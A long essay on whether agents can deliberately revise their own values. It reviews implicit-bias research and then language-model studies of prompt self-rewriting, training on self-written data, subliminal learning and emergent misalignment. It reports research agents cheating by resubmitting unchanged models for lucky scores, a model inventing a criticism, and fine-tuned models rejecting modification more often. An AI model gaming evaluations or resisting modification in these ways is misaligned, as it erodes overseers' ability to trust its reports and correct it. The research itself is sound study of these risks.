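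Neil Levy calls implicit attitudes "patchy endorsements". He thinks they have enough structure to take part in some inferences, but respond to some reasons and not to others that are just as good. Rozin's group found that people also avoided a bottle labelled "not sodium cyanide", as if the poison's name had affected their attitude and the "not" hadn't. On Levy's view, the manager might be moved by learning that her favourite company's rescue was run by a woman, but not by a table of statistics. The view's weakness is that almost any mixture of results fits it, unless someone can say beforehand which reasons will work.

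### When one fact is enough

The best evidence that implicit attitudes respond to reasons comes from Thomas Mann and Melissa Ferguson. Their participants read about a man called Francis West, who broke into his neighbours' houses, did a lot of damage and took "precious things", and they formed a negative implicit evaluation of him. This became positive when they learned that the houses had been on fire and that the precious things were children. A heroic deed that didn't explain the break-ins had less effect. These results are difficult for the associative account to explain. One sentence outweighed everything participants had already read because it changed what West's earlier acts meant, but the associative account treats attitudes as mere links, which have no meaning that could change.

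Aiden Gregg and colleagues found nearly the opposite in a study of two imaginary tribes. Asking people to suppose that one tribe was good and the other bad was enough to create an implicit preference. But when the researchers then asked them to suppose the reverse, their stated preferences switched while their implicit ones hardly moved. This fits Levy's view better than Mandelbaum's. The results may differ because the fire explains why Francis broke in, while the reversal doesn't explain what people first supposed about the tribes.

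The attitudes in both studies were new. The manager has spent decades seeing men in charge, in offices and in films, and no single fact could change the meaning of everything she has seen the way the fire changed the meaning of two break-ins. The large tests of long-held attitudes are more relevant to her.

### A contest between seventeen methods

Lai, Marini and colleagues (2014), in *Reducing Implicit Racial Preferences*, held a contest for researchers to reduce people's implicit preference for white people over Black people. The teams entered 17 methods, most of which took about five minutes, and could improve them between the four rounds of testing. The 17,021 volunteers, none of them Black, each used one method or none and then took an IAT about race.

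The researchers measured each method's effect as *d*, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. Eight methods worked. In the most effective (*d* = 0.49), participants read a story in which a white man attacks them and a Black man rescues them. Its effect doubled when the team made the story longer and more vivid after the first round. Practising the test with admired Black people and notorious white people also worked (0.40). Taking a Black person's perspective, imagining a friendly meeting, and four of the five appeals to egalitarian values had no effect. The fifth appeal worked, but it also told participants to think "Black = Good" during the test.

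A made-up story is no evidence about anyone, so it should not have changed a belief that responds only to evidence. Vivid imagining worked where appeals to principle failed, which seems to favour Gendler's view. But the researchers also told participants to keep the story in mind during the test and said the test was supposed to confirm the story's message, so some participants may have been following instructions. When the researchers simply told participants how to fake a low score, the effect was 0.39.

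It is also unclear which attitude changed. One team had participants imagine surviving a nuclear war with a group of mostly Black friends, which had no reliable effect (0.12). When the team added white enemies, the effect rose to 0.73, though it was only 0.21 in the following round. Because the IAT compares two groups, people can lower their scores by thinking worse of white people, which is probably not what someone who wants to be fair intends. B has the same problem when it tests itself on washing machines and learns only the ratio between its weights.

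### The next day

In a sequel with the same main title, Lai, Skinner and colleagues (2016) tested whether the effects last. They took the eight successful methods and the faking instructions, and ran two studies with 6,321 students in total. In the larger study, students at 17 American universities took the IAT before using a method, immediately afterwards, and again about two days later on average. These are the average scores for some of the groups, each with about 500 students, where zero means no preference:

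| Method | Before | Immediately after | Second session |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Story of attack and rescue | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.43 |
| If-then plan | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| Pairing Black faces with good words, white faces with bad | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| Faking | 0.55 | −0.16 | 0.46 |

All nine methods worked immediately, but none had a reliable effect by the second session. The effects were no larger in students who came back sooner than in those who came back later, so they had probably disappeared within about a day. The if-then plan, in which students resolved to think "good" whenever they saw a Black face, came closest to having a lasting effect. Across both studies, its effect after the delay was 0.12, with an interval that barely excluded zero. The larger study could easily have missed a lasting effect that small, but not one as large as the story's effect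 on the first day.

If a value is a lasting disposition, these methods did not change one. They may have changed what came to mind during the test. It is implausible that the students who faked their scores came to prefer Black people for an hour and then changed back, and the other groups' scores fell and recovered in much the same way.

The results are also a problem for the associative account, because pairing faces with words is the method one would choose on that account, and it was among the least effective. *Evaluative conditioning interventions* (2025), a meta-analysis of experiments that use such pairings to change attitudes, reports a small average effect of 0.21 across 23,845 participants. The effect was larger when measured immediately than after a delay, and there was some evidence that unsuccessful studies had gone unpublished. A defender of the account can fairly reply that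 a few minutes of pairings could hardly outweigh a lifetime of them. This means that the brief experiments can't refute the account, and that the manager would need a method she could keep up for a long time.

### Whether behaviour follows

The manager presumably cares more about whom she promotes than about her reaction times. *A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures* (Forscher, Lai and colleagues, 2019) combined 492 studies with 87,418 participants to test whether changing implicit measures also changes behaviour. The studies covered addiction and anxiety as well as prejudice. The average effect on implicit measures was 0.23 for procedures that directly weakened an association and 0.29 for those that gave people a goal of being less biased. Effects on behaviour were mostly trivial, such as 0.10 for directly weakening an association. The exception was making people feel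 threatened, which had an effect of 0.39 on behaviour but barely changed implicit measures.

They also tested for mediation, which here means that a procedure changes behaviour by changing the implicit attitude. The usual estimate is a product:

indirect effect = *a* × *b*

Here *a* is the procedure's effect on the implicit measure, and *b* is how strongly the implicit measure is associated with behaviour after controlling for the procedure. An effect of 0.23 equals a correlation of about 0.11, and the average correlation between implicit measures and behaviour was 0.09. If that whole correlation were causal, the indirect effect would be about 0.01. The 63 samples with enough data showed no evidence of an indirect effect, but even the effect calculated above would have been tiny.

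One explanation that Forscher and colleagues consider is that the associations have little effect on behavior. They might be a "scar" left by ideas that often occur together in a person's surroundings. If so, the manager's slowness reflects the offices she has worked in, and removing it would not change whom she promotes. The association would not be an implicit value, since it would not shape her choices.

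The scar interpretation, as its proponents acknowledge, does not explain everything. It doesn't account for why implicit and stated attitudes agree more closely on subjects people have thought about a lot. It also fits poorly with studies of new attitudes, which the meta-analysis left out. In one such study, over 1,300 people read about unfamiliar policies that the researchers had randomly attributed to Democrats or Republicans. The party label changed people's implicit attitudes, which in turn changed their stated ones, both immediately and five days later. New attitudes thus seem to respond to reasons and to influence other attitudes. There is little evidence that old ones do either, and nobody has explained the difference.

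### Whether the test is too noisy

Defenders of implicit attitudes often reply that the IAT is too unreliable to settle such questions. A person's score depends partly on how well she switches between tasks, and it varies from day to day. In the 2016 study by Lai and colleagues, IAT scores from different sessions correlated at only about 0.25, while people's stated preferences correlated at 0.86. The study used a shortened IAT, which probably lowered the correlation between IAT scores.

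Noise in two measures hides part of the connection between them. The standard formula is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(*R*₁ × *R*₂)

where *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the reliabilities of the two measures, from 0 for pure noise to 1 for none. Suppose that the IAT's reliability is 0.25 and that of the measure of behaviour is 0.5. An observed correlation of 0.09 then implies a true one of about 0.25, which would be well worth knowing about. If the IAT's reliability is 0.8, the true correlation is only about 0.14. Both figures for the IAT are realistic, because two halves of the same test agree much better than two tests on different days. The higher figure is appropriate for the attitude someone has during the test, and the lower one for an attitude that lasts.

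So noise may well have hidden a real link between implicit attitudes and behaviour, but it can't explain why the effects in the table disappeared. Random errors mostly cancel out in the average of 500 people, and the same noisy test had detected the effects two days earlier. Forscher and colleagues point out that noise in the IAT also can't explain why the procedures changed behaviour so little, because that comparison doesn't use the IAT. But the measures of behaviour may be poor, since many studies recorded only one act, such as how close a participant sat to a Black person.

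Better measurement would help, and researchers have tried to make implicit measures more reliable by modelling each person's performance over repeated tests, according to a laboratory page at Washington University in St. Louis. Longer studies would also help, since only 17 samples in the meta-analysis used procedures lasting more than one session.

### Weeks of practice

In *Long-term reduction in implicit race bias*, Devine, Forscher and colleagues (2012) treated bias as a habit that people can break if they notice it, care about it and practise. They gave 91 students their IAT scores, then showed 53 of them a 45-minute presentation on how implicit bias can lead to discrimination. The presentation also taught five strategies, including replacing a stereotyped response with a fairer one, imagining people who defy the stereotype, and seeking more contact with Black people. The students decided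 when to use them.

The trained students' average score fell from 0.47 to 0.32 after four weeks and 0.30 after eight. The untrained students' average rose from 0.42 to 0.54, then fell to 0.47. The brief methods failed to produce such a lasting change. However, nearly half of the trained students' improvement relative to the untrained students at four weeks comes from the untrained students getting worse. Trained students who were more concerned about discrimination two weeks after the training, or who had said they were likely to use the strategies, had lower scores later. That fits the idea that effort matters, but more motivated students may differ in other ways.

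A larger study did not replicate the result. In *Breaking the prejudice habit*, Forscher, Mitamura and colleagues (2017) tested 292 students every other day for two weeks. IAT scores fell by about 0.011 a day in both trained and untrained students. Taking the test so often may have lowered everyone's scores and hidden an effect of the training, or the original finding may have been a fluke. *Developing scientifically validated bias and diversity trainings that work*, a later review, calls the eight-week fall in IAT scores unprecedented and still unmatched.

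Students who received the training did become more concerned about discrimination than untrained students, and were more likely to describe biased acts as wrong. Two years later, the researchers recruited some of the students again, and the trained ones were more likely to object on a public forum to an essay that endorsed racial stereotyping. Forscher and colleagues argued in 2017 that such changes matter more for long-term behaviour than changes in implicit bias do. If so, the trained students resemble B after it has written itself the note "count noise double". They have a stronger explicit value and act on it, while their implicit one may have changed little.

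Evidence from outside the laboratory gives the manager little to rely on either. A systematic review of studies in real-world settings, *Interventions designed to reduce implicit prejudices and implicit stereotypes*, found no method reliable enough to recommend. *Initial evaluation of an intervention to address provider implicit bias* reports a small pilot with clinicians who treat children with sickle cell disease. Before the training, 81% of the clinicians had pro-white scores for adult faces, and three months later 78% did.

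Implicit attitudes do change over longer periods. *Why Antibias Interventions (Need Not) Fail* notes that over 13 years, attitudes about race, gender and sexual orientation moved towards equality, while those about elderly and disabled people did not. The data don't show what caused this, but changes in what people see around them are an obvious candidate. In the 2017 study, students' IAT scores were also slightly lower when they had been meeting more Black people than usual. This may be the most useful hint for the manager, since she can choose some of what surrounds her. The influence of surroundings would also explain why the effects of brief methods fade, because people go straight back to the surroundings that gave them the attitude.

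### Deciding and arranging

Philosophers distinguish direct from indirect control over an attitude. A person has direct control if she can change the attitude just by making up her mind, as the woman who wonders whether she resents her brother normally can. A person has indirect control if she can change the attitude only by doing other things. In Pascal's classic example, someone who accepts that he would be better off believing in God can't simply decide to believe, so Pascal tells him to take holy water, have masses said and wait for faith to follow.

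If implicit attitudes are associations or aliefs, the manager has only indirect control over hers. Mandelbaum's view that they are unconscious beliefs gives her less direct control than it seems to. Nobody can adopt a belief merely because it would be good to have, and the same should hold for an unconscious belief. Her judgement that the attitude is unfair gives her a reason to want to lose it, but it isn't evidence that women lead well. Mann and Ferguson's participants came to like Francis West because they learned something about him, not because they decided to. The manager can look for facts that might have the same effect on her, but this is also indirect control.

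She could also try other indirect methods. She could practise noticing when she credits a man with a woman's idea, or ask to work under a woman she admires. She could make an if-then plan, such as "If I open an application from a woman, I will read her results first." She makes the decision once, and the situation is then supposed to prompt the response. She could also have someone remove the names from the applications so that they don't trigger the attitude.

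Removing the names makes her decisions fairer but doesn't change her attitude, which she will still have when she chairs a meeting. An if-then plan at first only overrides the attitude in the situations it mentions, though the new response might become a habit in time. Only practice and new surroundings are meant to change the attitude itself, and there is little evidence that a person can use them to do so. Controlling an attitude's effects may be enough for many purposes, but an agent that mistakes this for revision won't expect the old value to affect what it does in situations it didn't plan for.

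### Whether indirect change is deliberate

Suppose the manager spends two years on this and the slowness disappears. She didn't change her attitude just by deciding to, but it seems right to call the revision deliberate. Similarly, a woman who trains for a marathon gets fit on purpose, even though she can't get fit just by deciding to. A revision is deliberate because of the judgement behind it, however many steps lie between that judgement and the change.

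The steps must lead to the change in roughly the way the agent intended. If a man who wants to care less about status sets out for a monastery, and a fever on the way destroys his ambition, his decision caused the change, but he did not revise his value deliberately. It also matters who judged that the change was needed. The students who read the story of the attack and rescue read it because a researcher gave it to them, so even a lasting effect would not have been their own revision. Students who chose to practise Devine's strategies because they disliked their scores came much closer to deliberate revision.

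If the manager conditions herself by staring at paired faces and words until her reactions change, the revision as a whole rests on her judgement that women lead as well as men do. But the conditioning itself bypasses her reason. The new attitude has no better grounds than the old one, and an advertiser could have given it to her in the same way without her judging anything. Bypassing reason is a more serious problem when the agent can't yet say what it is trying to value or why.

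The philosopher Agnes Callard discusses this case in *Aspiration* (2018). A student who enrols in a music appreciation class may want to love classical music although it mostly bores her. She can't give the real reason for loving it, because only someone who already loves it fully understands that reason. If she says she wants a good grade or to impress her friends, she knows that this is not really the point. Callard calls her reasons proleptic, meaning that she acts on a partial grasp of a value and expects to understand it better later. She bribes herself with chocolate to sit through a symphony and regards needing it as a shortcoming.

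Callard's account responds to a dilemma about changing oneself. If a student trying to love music already has values that support loving it, she is only working out what she values. If she doesn't, the new value seems to come from outside her, and she can't take credit for it. Callard answers that the student is guided by a value she has only begun to see, and that her earlier self need not contain the justification for it. Learning to see that value is long work that she does herself. An ambitious student, by contrast, works towards something whose value she already grasps, such as a high salary.

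On Callard's account, B's plan to train itself on the purchases of a neighbour who can't bear noise could produce a change that is B's own, even if B can't state the new value. But the student listens, notices what she is missing, asks her teacher about it and listens again, so her own improving judgement guides each stage. If B copied the neighbour's choices in a single run of training, it would contribute nothing after the decision to start. That looks more like arranging to be influenced than like aspiration. B would come closer to aspiration if it trained a little at a time and stopped to consider whether it now understood what the neighbour had against noise.

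Aspiration carries its own risk, because trying to acquire a value also changes the standard by which the agent will judge the result. Like the music student, a cult recruit may start with a vague sense that there is something in it, work hard to see what the others see, and end up sure that he was right to try. His final conviction doesn't distinguish him from the student. His friends may be able to tell the difference, and so may he if he pauses while he can still remember his doubts and take them seriously. The student can drop the class in the third week because the music still bores her, or because she has noticed that she is only learning to say the right things about it. An agent that changes itself overnight has no chance to reconsider partway through.

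## How a language model could change its own values

The manager can change her implicit attitude only through practice and by changing her surroundings. A language model has more direct ways to change its values, if its developer allows them. It can rewrite its system prompt, the standing instructions it reads before a conversation. It may be able to influence its own activations. Its weights are numbers in a file, so further training can change them. Only a change in the weights alters an implicit value. A new prompt lasts as long as someone keeps it in place, and a change in activations lasts only while the model processes one text.

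### Rewriting the instructions

In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Oleg Stroganov let six models rewrite their own system prompts: GPT-4o (mid-2024), Grok-4 (mid-2025), and Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3 Pro (all late 2025). Each model began with an empty prompt. It could draft a new one, test it by talking to a copy of itself that used the draft, and then adopt it, discard it or declare that no more changes were needed. Stroganov asked the models to make themselves better, to make themselves happier, or to do whatever they liked. He ran each model three times with each request, for a total of 54 runs.

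The two Claude models always stopped on their own, after about three versions on average. GPT-4o did so in one run out of nine. Stroganov normally ended a run after 20 versions, but he let one GPT-4o run continue to version 101 without it stopping. In one run, Sonnet cut its prompt from 269 words to eight: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together."

Clarity, curiosity and honesty each appeared as values in at least five of every model's nine runs, usually from the first version on. No model wrote itself a value that favoured deception, manipulation or harm. The wording was less stable, and in 22 runs the words for honesty, helpfulness, safety or uncertainty disappeared from the prompt at some point. The shared values probably come from the models' training rather than from the rewriting. Stroganov asked five of the models directly what they valued, and each model's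 final prompts were closer to its own answers than to any other model's.

To find out whether the changes to the prompts also affected the models' answers, Stroganov compared successive prompts from the runs in which models tried to improve themselves. He had the model answer one of its own test questions under the old prompt and under the new one. The same model, using the old prompt, then chose the better answer without knowing which prompt had produced it. It judged each pair of answers in both orders, and a verdict counted only if it chose the same answer both times.

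| Model | New version better | Old version better | No consistent verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Stroganov left out Gemini-3 Pro because Google no longer offered it. The Claude models did best, but most of their wins came from their first prompt, which was compared with no prompt.

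None of GPT-4o's 20 revisions to its prompt made a difference it could reliably detect, and it kept revising without being able to tell whether the changes helped. Between versions 49 and 50, for example, it changed "Enhanced" to "Unbounded" and "Innovative" to "Pioneering", kept the same eight sections, and called the result a "remarkable evolution". All 20 comparisons were ties because GPT-4o's verdict changed whenever the order of the answers was reversed. If it had picked at random, about half of its verdicts would have stayed the same, so it seems to have been choosing by position and could have missed small differences between the answers.

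GPT-5.1's revisions lost more than twice as often as they won. Its prompts grew from about 800 words to 2,400, and the judge tended to prefer the shorter, more concrete answers that the earlier versions produced. But there were only 11 clear verdicts, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 23% of the time if neither version were better. None of the 631 notes in which the models explained their decisions mentioned that a test result might be due to chance.

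A model can also misdescribe a value that is written down in front of it. When Opus 4.5 asked a copy of itself what it would change in its prompt, the copy complained that the word "sycophancy" appeared several times. The word did not appear, and the copy admitted making up the criticism.

A written value can still change what a model does. In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026) gave short statements of values to agents based on Claude Opus 5, and the agents then improved a program over 15 sessions. One statement, "openness", was to prefer bold changes, and another, "conservation", was to reuse proven methods. In a programming contest problem that involves drawing a polygon, every agent with the conservation statement kept a simple column-by-column search, while every agent with the openness statement abandoned it. The agents with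 the openness statement scored higher on average.

The researchers then let agents revise their statements while working on the same problem. They compared six groups, including one given an irrelevant text and one that began with the statement that it had no values. With fixed statements, the groups' average scores ranged from 511,544 for conservation to 571,927 for openness, a gap of about 60,000. With revisable statements, they ranged from 536,851 to 557,242, a gap of about 20,000, or about a third of the earlier gap.

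The scores moved closer together, but that doesn't show that the values did. The revised statements grew to several times their original length and mostly became advice about the task. An agent that first favours bold changes and one that first favours caution may both end up writing down whatever worked. That is closer to Nguyen's value capture than to a judgement that caution is bad to value, since the contest score seems to have determined what went into the statement. Liang and colleagues did not test whether the revised statements would help with any other task.

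A new system prompt is the equivalent of B's note to "count noise double", because it leaves the weights as they were.

### Thinking about something on request

The experiments with injected thoughts tested whether models detect changes to their activations. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* also describes a test of whether models can make such changes themselves. Lindsey asked Claude models to write a given sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", and measured how closely the activations matched the vector for that word.

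The match was closer when he told a model to think about aquariums than when he told it not to. Even then, the match was often closer than it was for words he had not mentioned. Promising a reward for thinking about the word worked about as well as asking directly. In Claude Opus 4.1, the trace of the word faded before the last layer, so it had almost no effect on what the model wrote. In the older Claude 3 models, the trace lasted through the last layer.

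Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, adapted a technique called neurofeedback, in which a person watches a reading of their own brain activity and tries to raise or lower it. They chose a direction in a model's activations, such as one that separates moral from immoral behaviour. They showed the model up to 256 sentences, each labelled 1 or 0 according to where its activations lay along that direction, and asked the model to imitate one of the labels. They measured its control as

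*d* = (*m*₁ − *m*₀) / *s*

Here *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the average positions along the direction when the model imitates 1 and 0, and *s* is the typical spread. If the averages are 1.2 and 0.4 and the spread is 0.5, *d* is 1.6.

Models could control their activations along the moral direction fairly well when they wrote their own sentences. But a model can do this just by writing about something kind or cruel, because the words themselves produce the activations. When the researchers supplied the sentence, control was much weaker, and in the early layers it was close to zero. Control was also imprecise. Asking a model to move its activations along one of the directions in which they vary most was usually a less effective way to move them along that direction than asking for other directions.

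Lindsey points out that the examples in this experiment prompt the model to write a certain kind of sentence, so the activations may reflect only a plan to write one, even when somebody else supplies the words. He acknowledges a similar problem in his own experiment. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) concludes that models' ability to introspect depends heavily on context, and that researchers do not fully understand what determines it.

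Even perfect control of this kind would not change a network's values. A network computes new activations for each text, and thinking about aquariums leaves its weights unchanged. If B concentrates on noise in one shop, it may buy a quieter machine there, but it will choose as usual in the next shop unless something makes it concentrate on noise again. If a standing instruction does that every time, the instruction persists while B's values stay the same.

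A momentary change could still help produce a lasting one. B could concentrate on noise while choosing one machine from each of thousands of pairs, record its choices, and then train on them.

### Training on self-written data

Language models can already write training data for themselves. In a method called SEAL, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, gave a model a short passage and had it list things that follow from the passage. They fine-tuned the model on its own list, then asked it questions about the passage without showing it the passage again:

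θ′ = train(θ, *E*)

Here θ stands for the weights before training, *E* for the list the model wrote, and θ′ for the weights after training. The model wrote five lists for each passage. The list that improved its answers most then served as an example for writing later lists, so the model learned which kind of data trains it best.

A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters answered 32.7% of the questions correctly with no training, and 33.5% after training on the passage itself. Training on lists it had written raised this to 39.7%, and after two rounds of learning to write better lists it reached 47.0%. Training it on lists written by the much larger GPT-4.1 gave 46.3%. None of this training required the model to locate anything stored in its weights.

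Facts are easier to work with than values in one respect, because people had written questions and answers for each passage, whereas nobody has a set of correct answers about how much quiet is worth. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that a model could write its own questions while it can still see the passage. B could likewise write test choices for the value it wants, but it would first have to decide what it wants. As the Qwen model made more edits, its answers about earlier passages gradually got worse. An agent that revised several values in turn might undo its earlier revisions in the same way, though the experiment tested only facts.

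Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) came closer to changing values in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They studied ten faults in language models, including deception, power seeking, and sycophancy (here, giving in to a user's mistaken belief). Sycophancy is a value in the broad sense because it is a lasting disposition to favour one kind of answer. Some other faults, such as making claims that a source does not support, look more like errors than values.

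Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train each fault out of a small open model. An agent proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour, received a score and tried again, for up to two days. The score on each test was the share of the remaining gap that the training closed:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that rises from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half of the gap to 1.0. The agents had to improve on three to five tests at once, because failing to improve on any one test reduced their overall score to zero. When agents trained against only one test, the improvement did not carry over to others.

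For all ten faults, the best method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap for deception, while human researchers closed 20%. The comparison is unfair to the human researchers, because they could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

The rules barred the agents from using data from stronger models, and 74% of their methods trained the model partly on its own output. For sycophancy, nearly all the methods trained the model on those of its own answers that did not give in to the user. B would do much the same if it trained on choices it made while concentrating on noise.

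In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours, the best version, trained on only about 2,400 examples, scored 65% on a behavioural test covering all ten faults. The released version of Opus 4.8 scored 72%.

People chose the faults, and one model trained another, so no model revised itself on its own judgement. The method also requires a test that reveals the fault. Chen and colleagues point out that the agents have no target when a fault is unknown or very rare. An agent has the same difficulty with a value it has not noticed.

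The researchers also caught agents cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. An agent checking its own revision could unintentionally deceive itself in the same way if it repeated a test until the revision passed.

We don't know whether a model would choose to change itself if it could. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) reports that models say different things about being modified after they are fine-tuned on descriptions of what they are. Some of the fine-tuned models rejected modifications more often than the originals did. The models were responding to imaginary scenarios and had no access to their own weights. But the result fits the earlier suggestion that B's reaction to retraining is another learned disposition.

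### What else the training changes

Training can also pass on a trait that nobody can see in the data. Alex Cloud and colleagues described this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. In the usual experiment, a model instructed to love cats continues lists of three-digit numbers. The researchers remove everything except the numbers and fine-tune another copy of the model on them, without the instruction. That copy then names cats as its favourite animal more often. Something similar could happen to an agent that trains on its own output. If the instruction to concentrate on noise also gave B some other leaning, the retrained B might pick it up from examples that did not seem to show it.

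How dangerous this is remains uncertain. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the effect comes from training an adapter instead of the whole network. An adapter's rank limits how complicated a change it can make. Training Qwen on numbers from a wolf-loving model raised the share of its answers that mentioned wolves from 8.9% to 50.4% when the adapter had rank 32, but only to 22.0% at rank 256. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. It nearly disappeared when they removed the system prompt the model had seen during training, with 12.9% of answers mentioning wolves.

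These tests used small open models. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. OpenAI does not publish the details of how it fine-tunes those models, so the explanation may not apply to them. Fine-tuning with adapters is common and takes relatively little compute, and SEAL uses them, so an agent that trained itself might well use one.

Training on text can have hidden effects, just as training on lists of numbers can. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) describes training sets that look like ordinary helpful answers but reliably give a model one of eight behaviours that appear nowhere in them. B therefore can't rule out side effects by reading its examples.

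Fine-tuning a model on one kind of harmful example, such as insecure code, may also make it behave badly in unrelated situations, a broader side effect called emergent misalignment. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) compares models trained on risky financial advice with models trained on prudent advice. The risky advice raised a measure of self-interest by 41 percentage points in a Llama model but by only 6 points in a Qwen model, where the rise disappeared once the researchers excluded replies that took no position. Training on correct advice had a side effect too, as the Llama model's refusal rate for harmful requests fell 19 percentage points below the original model's.

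Researchers disagree about how dependable the effect is. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) calls it robust across model families, sizes and fine-tuning methods. But *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a replication attempt by Schreiber and Goldstein that found consistent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, mainly among the largest. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the effect depends on details as minor as the length of the replies in the training data. These findings are compatible if narrow training can cause broad harm in many kinds of model but doesn't always do so. Even when it does, the model behaves much worse on some questions than on others, as Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026).

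Researchers also disagree about the cause. The training may strengthen a bad character that the model can already play, the model may learn a bad intention from the examples, or the cause may be the training process itself. Two findings suggest that much depends on what was already in the model. Zhang and colleagues could use a model's activations before the training to predict how badly it would answer particular questions afterward. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that three of the five parts that matter most were the same in all the separately fine-tuned models it compares.

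B's examples would be harmless by comparison, but B could also learn more from them than it intended. If every example shows a buyer paying extra for quiet, B might start paying extra for comfort in general and spend too much on mattresses.

### Doubling B's aversion to noise

B first has to specify the change it wants. It could aim to "pay $600 to reduce noise by one point", which describes only the new value, or to "care twice as much as I do now", which has no definite meaning until the present amount is known. Either way, B needs some idea of how much it would pay now to judge that it should pay more, since it might already be willing to pay $600.

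Next it makes up pairs of machines and marks the choice it would like to make in each. If it has stated the target in dollars, it can use the formula

score = −6 × noise − 1 × price,

with price again in hundreds of dollars. Suppose one machine is quieter by *n* points and costs *p* hundred dollars more. B now buys it if *p* is less than 3*n*, and wants to buy it if *p* is less than 6*n*. Its present and intended choices therefore differ only if *p* lies between 3*n* and 6*n*. For machines two points apart, this means a price difference between $600 and $1,200. If B picks price differences at random between zero and $2,000, 30% of such pairs will fall in that range, so it can make useful examples without knowing the 3. It also needs some pairs with larger price differences, or it might learn to buy the quieter machine at any price.

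The formula includes only noise and price, so if B also likes a fast spin, examples marked with it will teach B to ignore the spin. To prevent that, B would have to write down everything it values in a washing machine, and it may not be able to.

B can solve this problem with an old copy of itself. For each pair, B leaves the quieter machine as it is, doubles the difference in noise, and has the copy choose. In the earlier example, one machine has noise 2 and costs $900, and the other has noise 4 and costs $200. Doubling the difference raises the second machine's noise to 6. With weights of −3 for noise and −1 for each $100, the copy scores the machines −15 and −20 and picks the quiet one, so B marks the quiet machine as the right choice in the original pair. Doubling the difference has the same effect as doubling the weight, because 3 × 2*n* = 6 × *n*. The copy's other values still affect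 its choice, and B can do all this without identifying the weight of 3 or listing those other values.

This method works only if B's dislike grows in proportion to the noise. But it has an advantage over the formula if B has misunderstood itself. Suppose B has really been avoiding heavy machines rather than noisy ones. Doubling the noise then makes no difference to the copy, so the marked choices are the ones B would make anyway and the training changes little. B will notice this when it tests the result. If B used the formula instead, it would acquire a new aversion to noise and might mistake it for a stronger version of an old one.

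B then trains a second copy of itself on the marked pairs and keeps the first copy unchanged.

Finally, B repeats its price test on the trained copy, whose choices should now flip at about $600 a point. B should decide in advance how many tests to run, so that it doesn't stop at the first lucky result. It should also take new measurements of the copy, because training can make an agent's description of itself outdated. In Blandfort and Pawar's experiments, this problem was small in Gemma and largest in Llama.

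B then compares the two copies on spin speed, on other appliances, and on questions unrelated to shopping, in case the training has had wider effects. It may still miss some choices that the old value still affects. If the trained copy pays $600 a point for washing machines but chooses hotel rooms as it did before, B will find this out only if it tests the copies on hotel rooms.

| Step | What B must know about its old value |
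|---|---|
| Judging that it should change | Roughly how much it pays for quiet now |
| Aiming for "$600 a point" | Nothing |
| Aiming for "twice as much" | That it avoids noise and not weight |
| Marking choices with the formula | Nothing about noise, but all its other values |
| Marking choices with the old copy | That its dislike is proportional to noise |
| Training | Nothing |
| Testing for the new value | Nothing |
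| Testing that the old value has gone | Where it would show |

### What researchers have tested so far

No published experiment seems to have had a model find a value in its own weights, judge it and change it. Researchers have tested most of these steps separately. Betley and colleagues, and Plunkett and colleagues, showed that models can describe preferences they acquired in training. SEAL shows that a model can write data that usefully changes its own weights, though only for facts and puzzles. Chen and colleagues showed that AI agents can change a disposition and check the result, but the agents worked on other models, and people had chosen the faults. Stroganov's models carried out every step by themselves, but they changed only their instructions.

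Judging whether a learned value is mistaken is the least tested step. Researchers have measured whether models' preferences are consistent and whether their advice fits the values they state, but not whether models can make this judgment about their own values.

An experiment that combined these steps looks possible with existing tools. Researchers could give a model a random preference, as Plunkett and colleagues did with their shoppers, and then give it evidence that the preference serves the shopper badly. The model would have to work out what it prefers, decide whether to change it, write its own training data and design its own tests. Because the researchers would know the original preference, they could check the model's account at each stage. Success would not settle whether a model could also revise the values it picks up from training, since most of those are broader and harder to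 describe than a recently planted preference.

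## Value drift when stated and learned values come apart

Suppose B has retrained itself to pay $600 per point of noise and has recorded that figure in its notes. It then keeps learning from the machines it buys. A year later the figure in the notes is still $600, but B may be paying $450 or $800. That would be value drift, a gradual change in an agent's values that no one, including the agent, decided on. If B guarded its written values, as Omohundro expects, it would protect the note, but that would not stop its choices from changing.

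### Checking the stated value

Rereading one's stated values is the easiest way to check for drift, but also the most likely to miss it. The language models that mostly kept the words "honesty" and "clarity" in their rewritten prompts could have done so however many times their weights changed.

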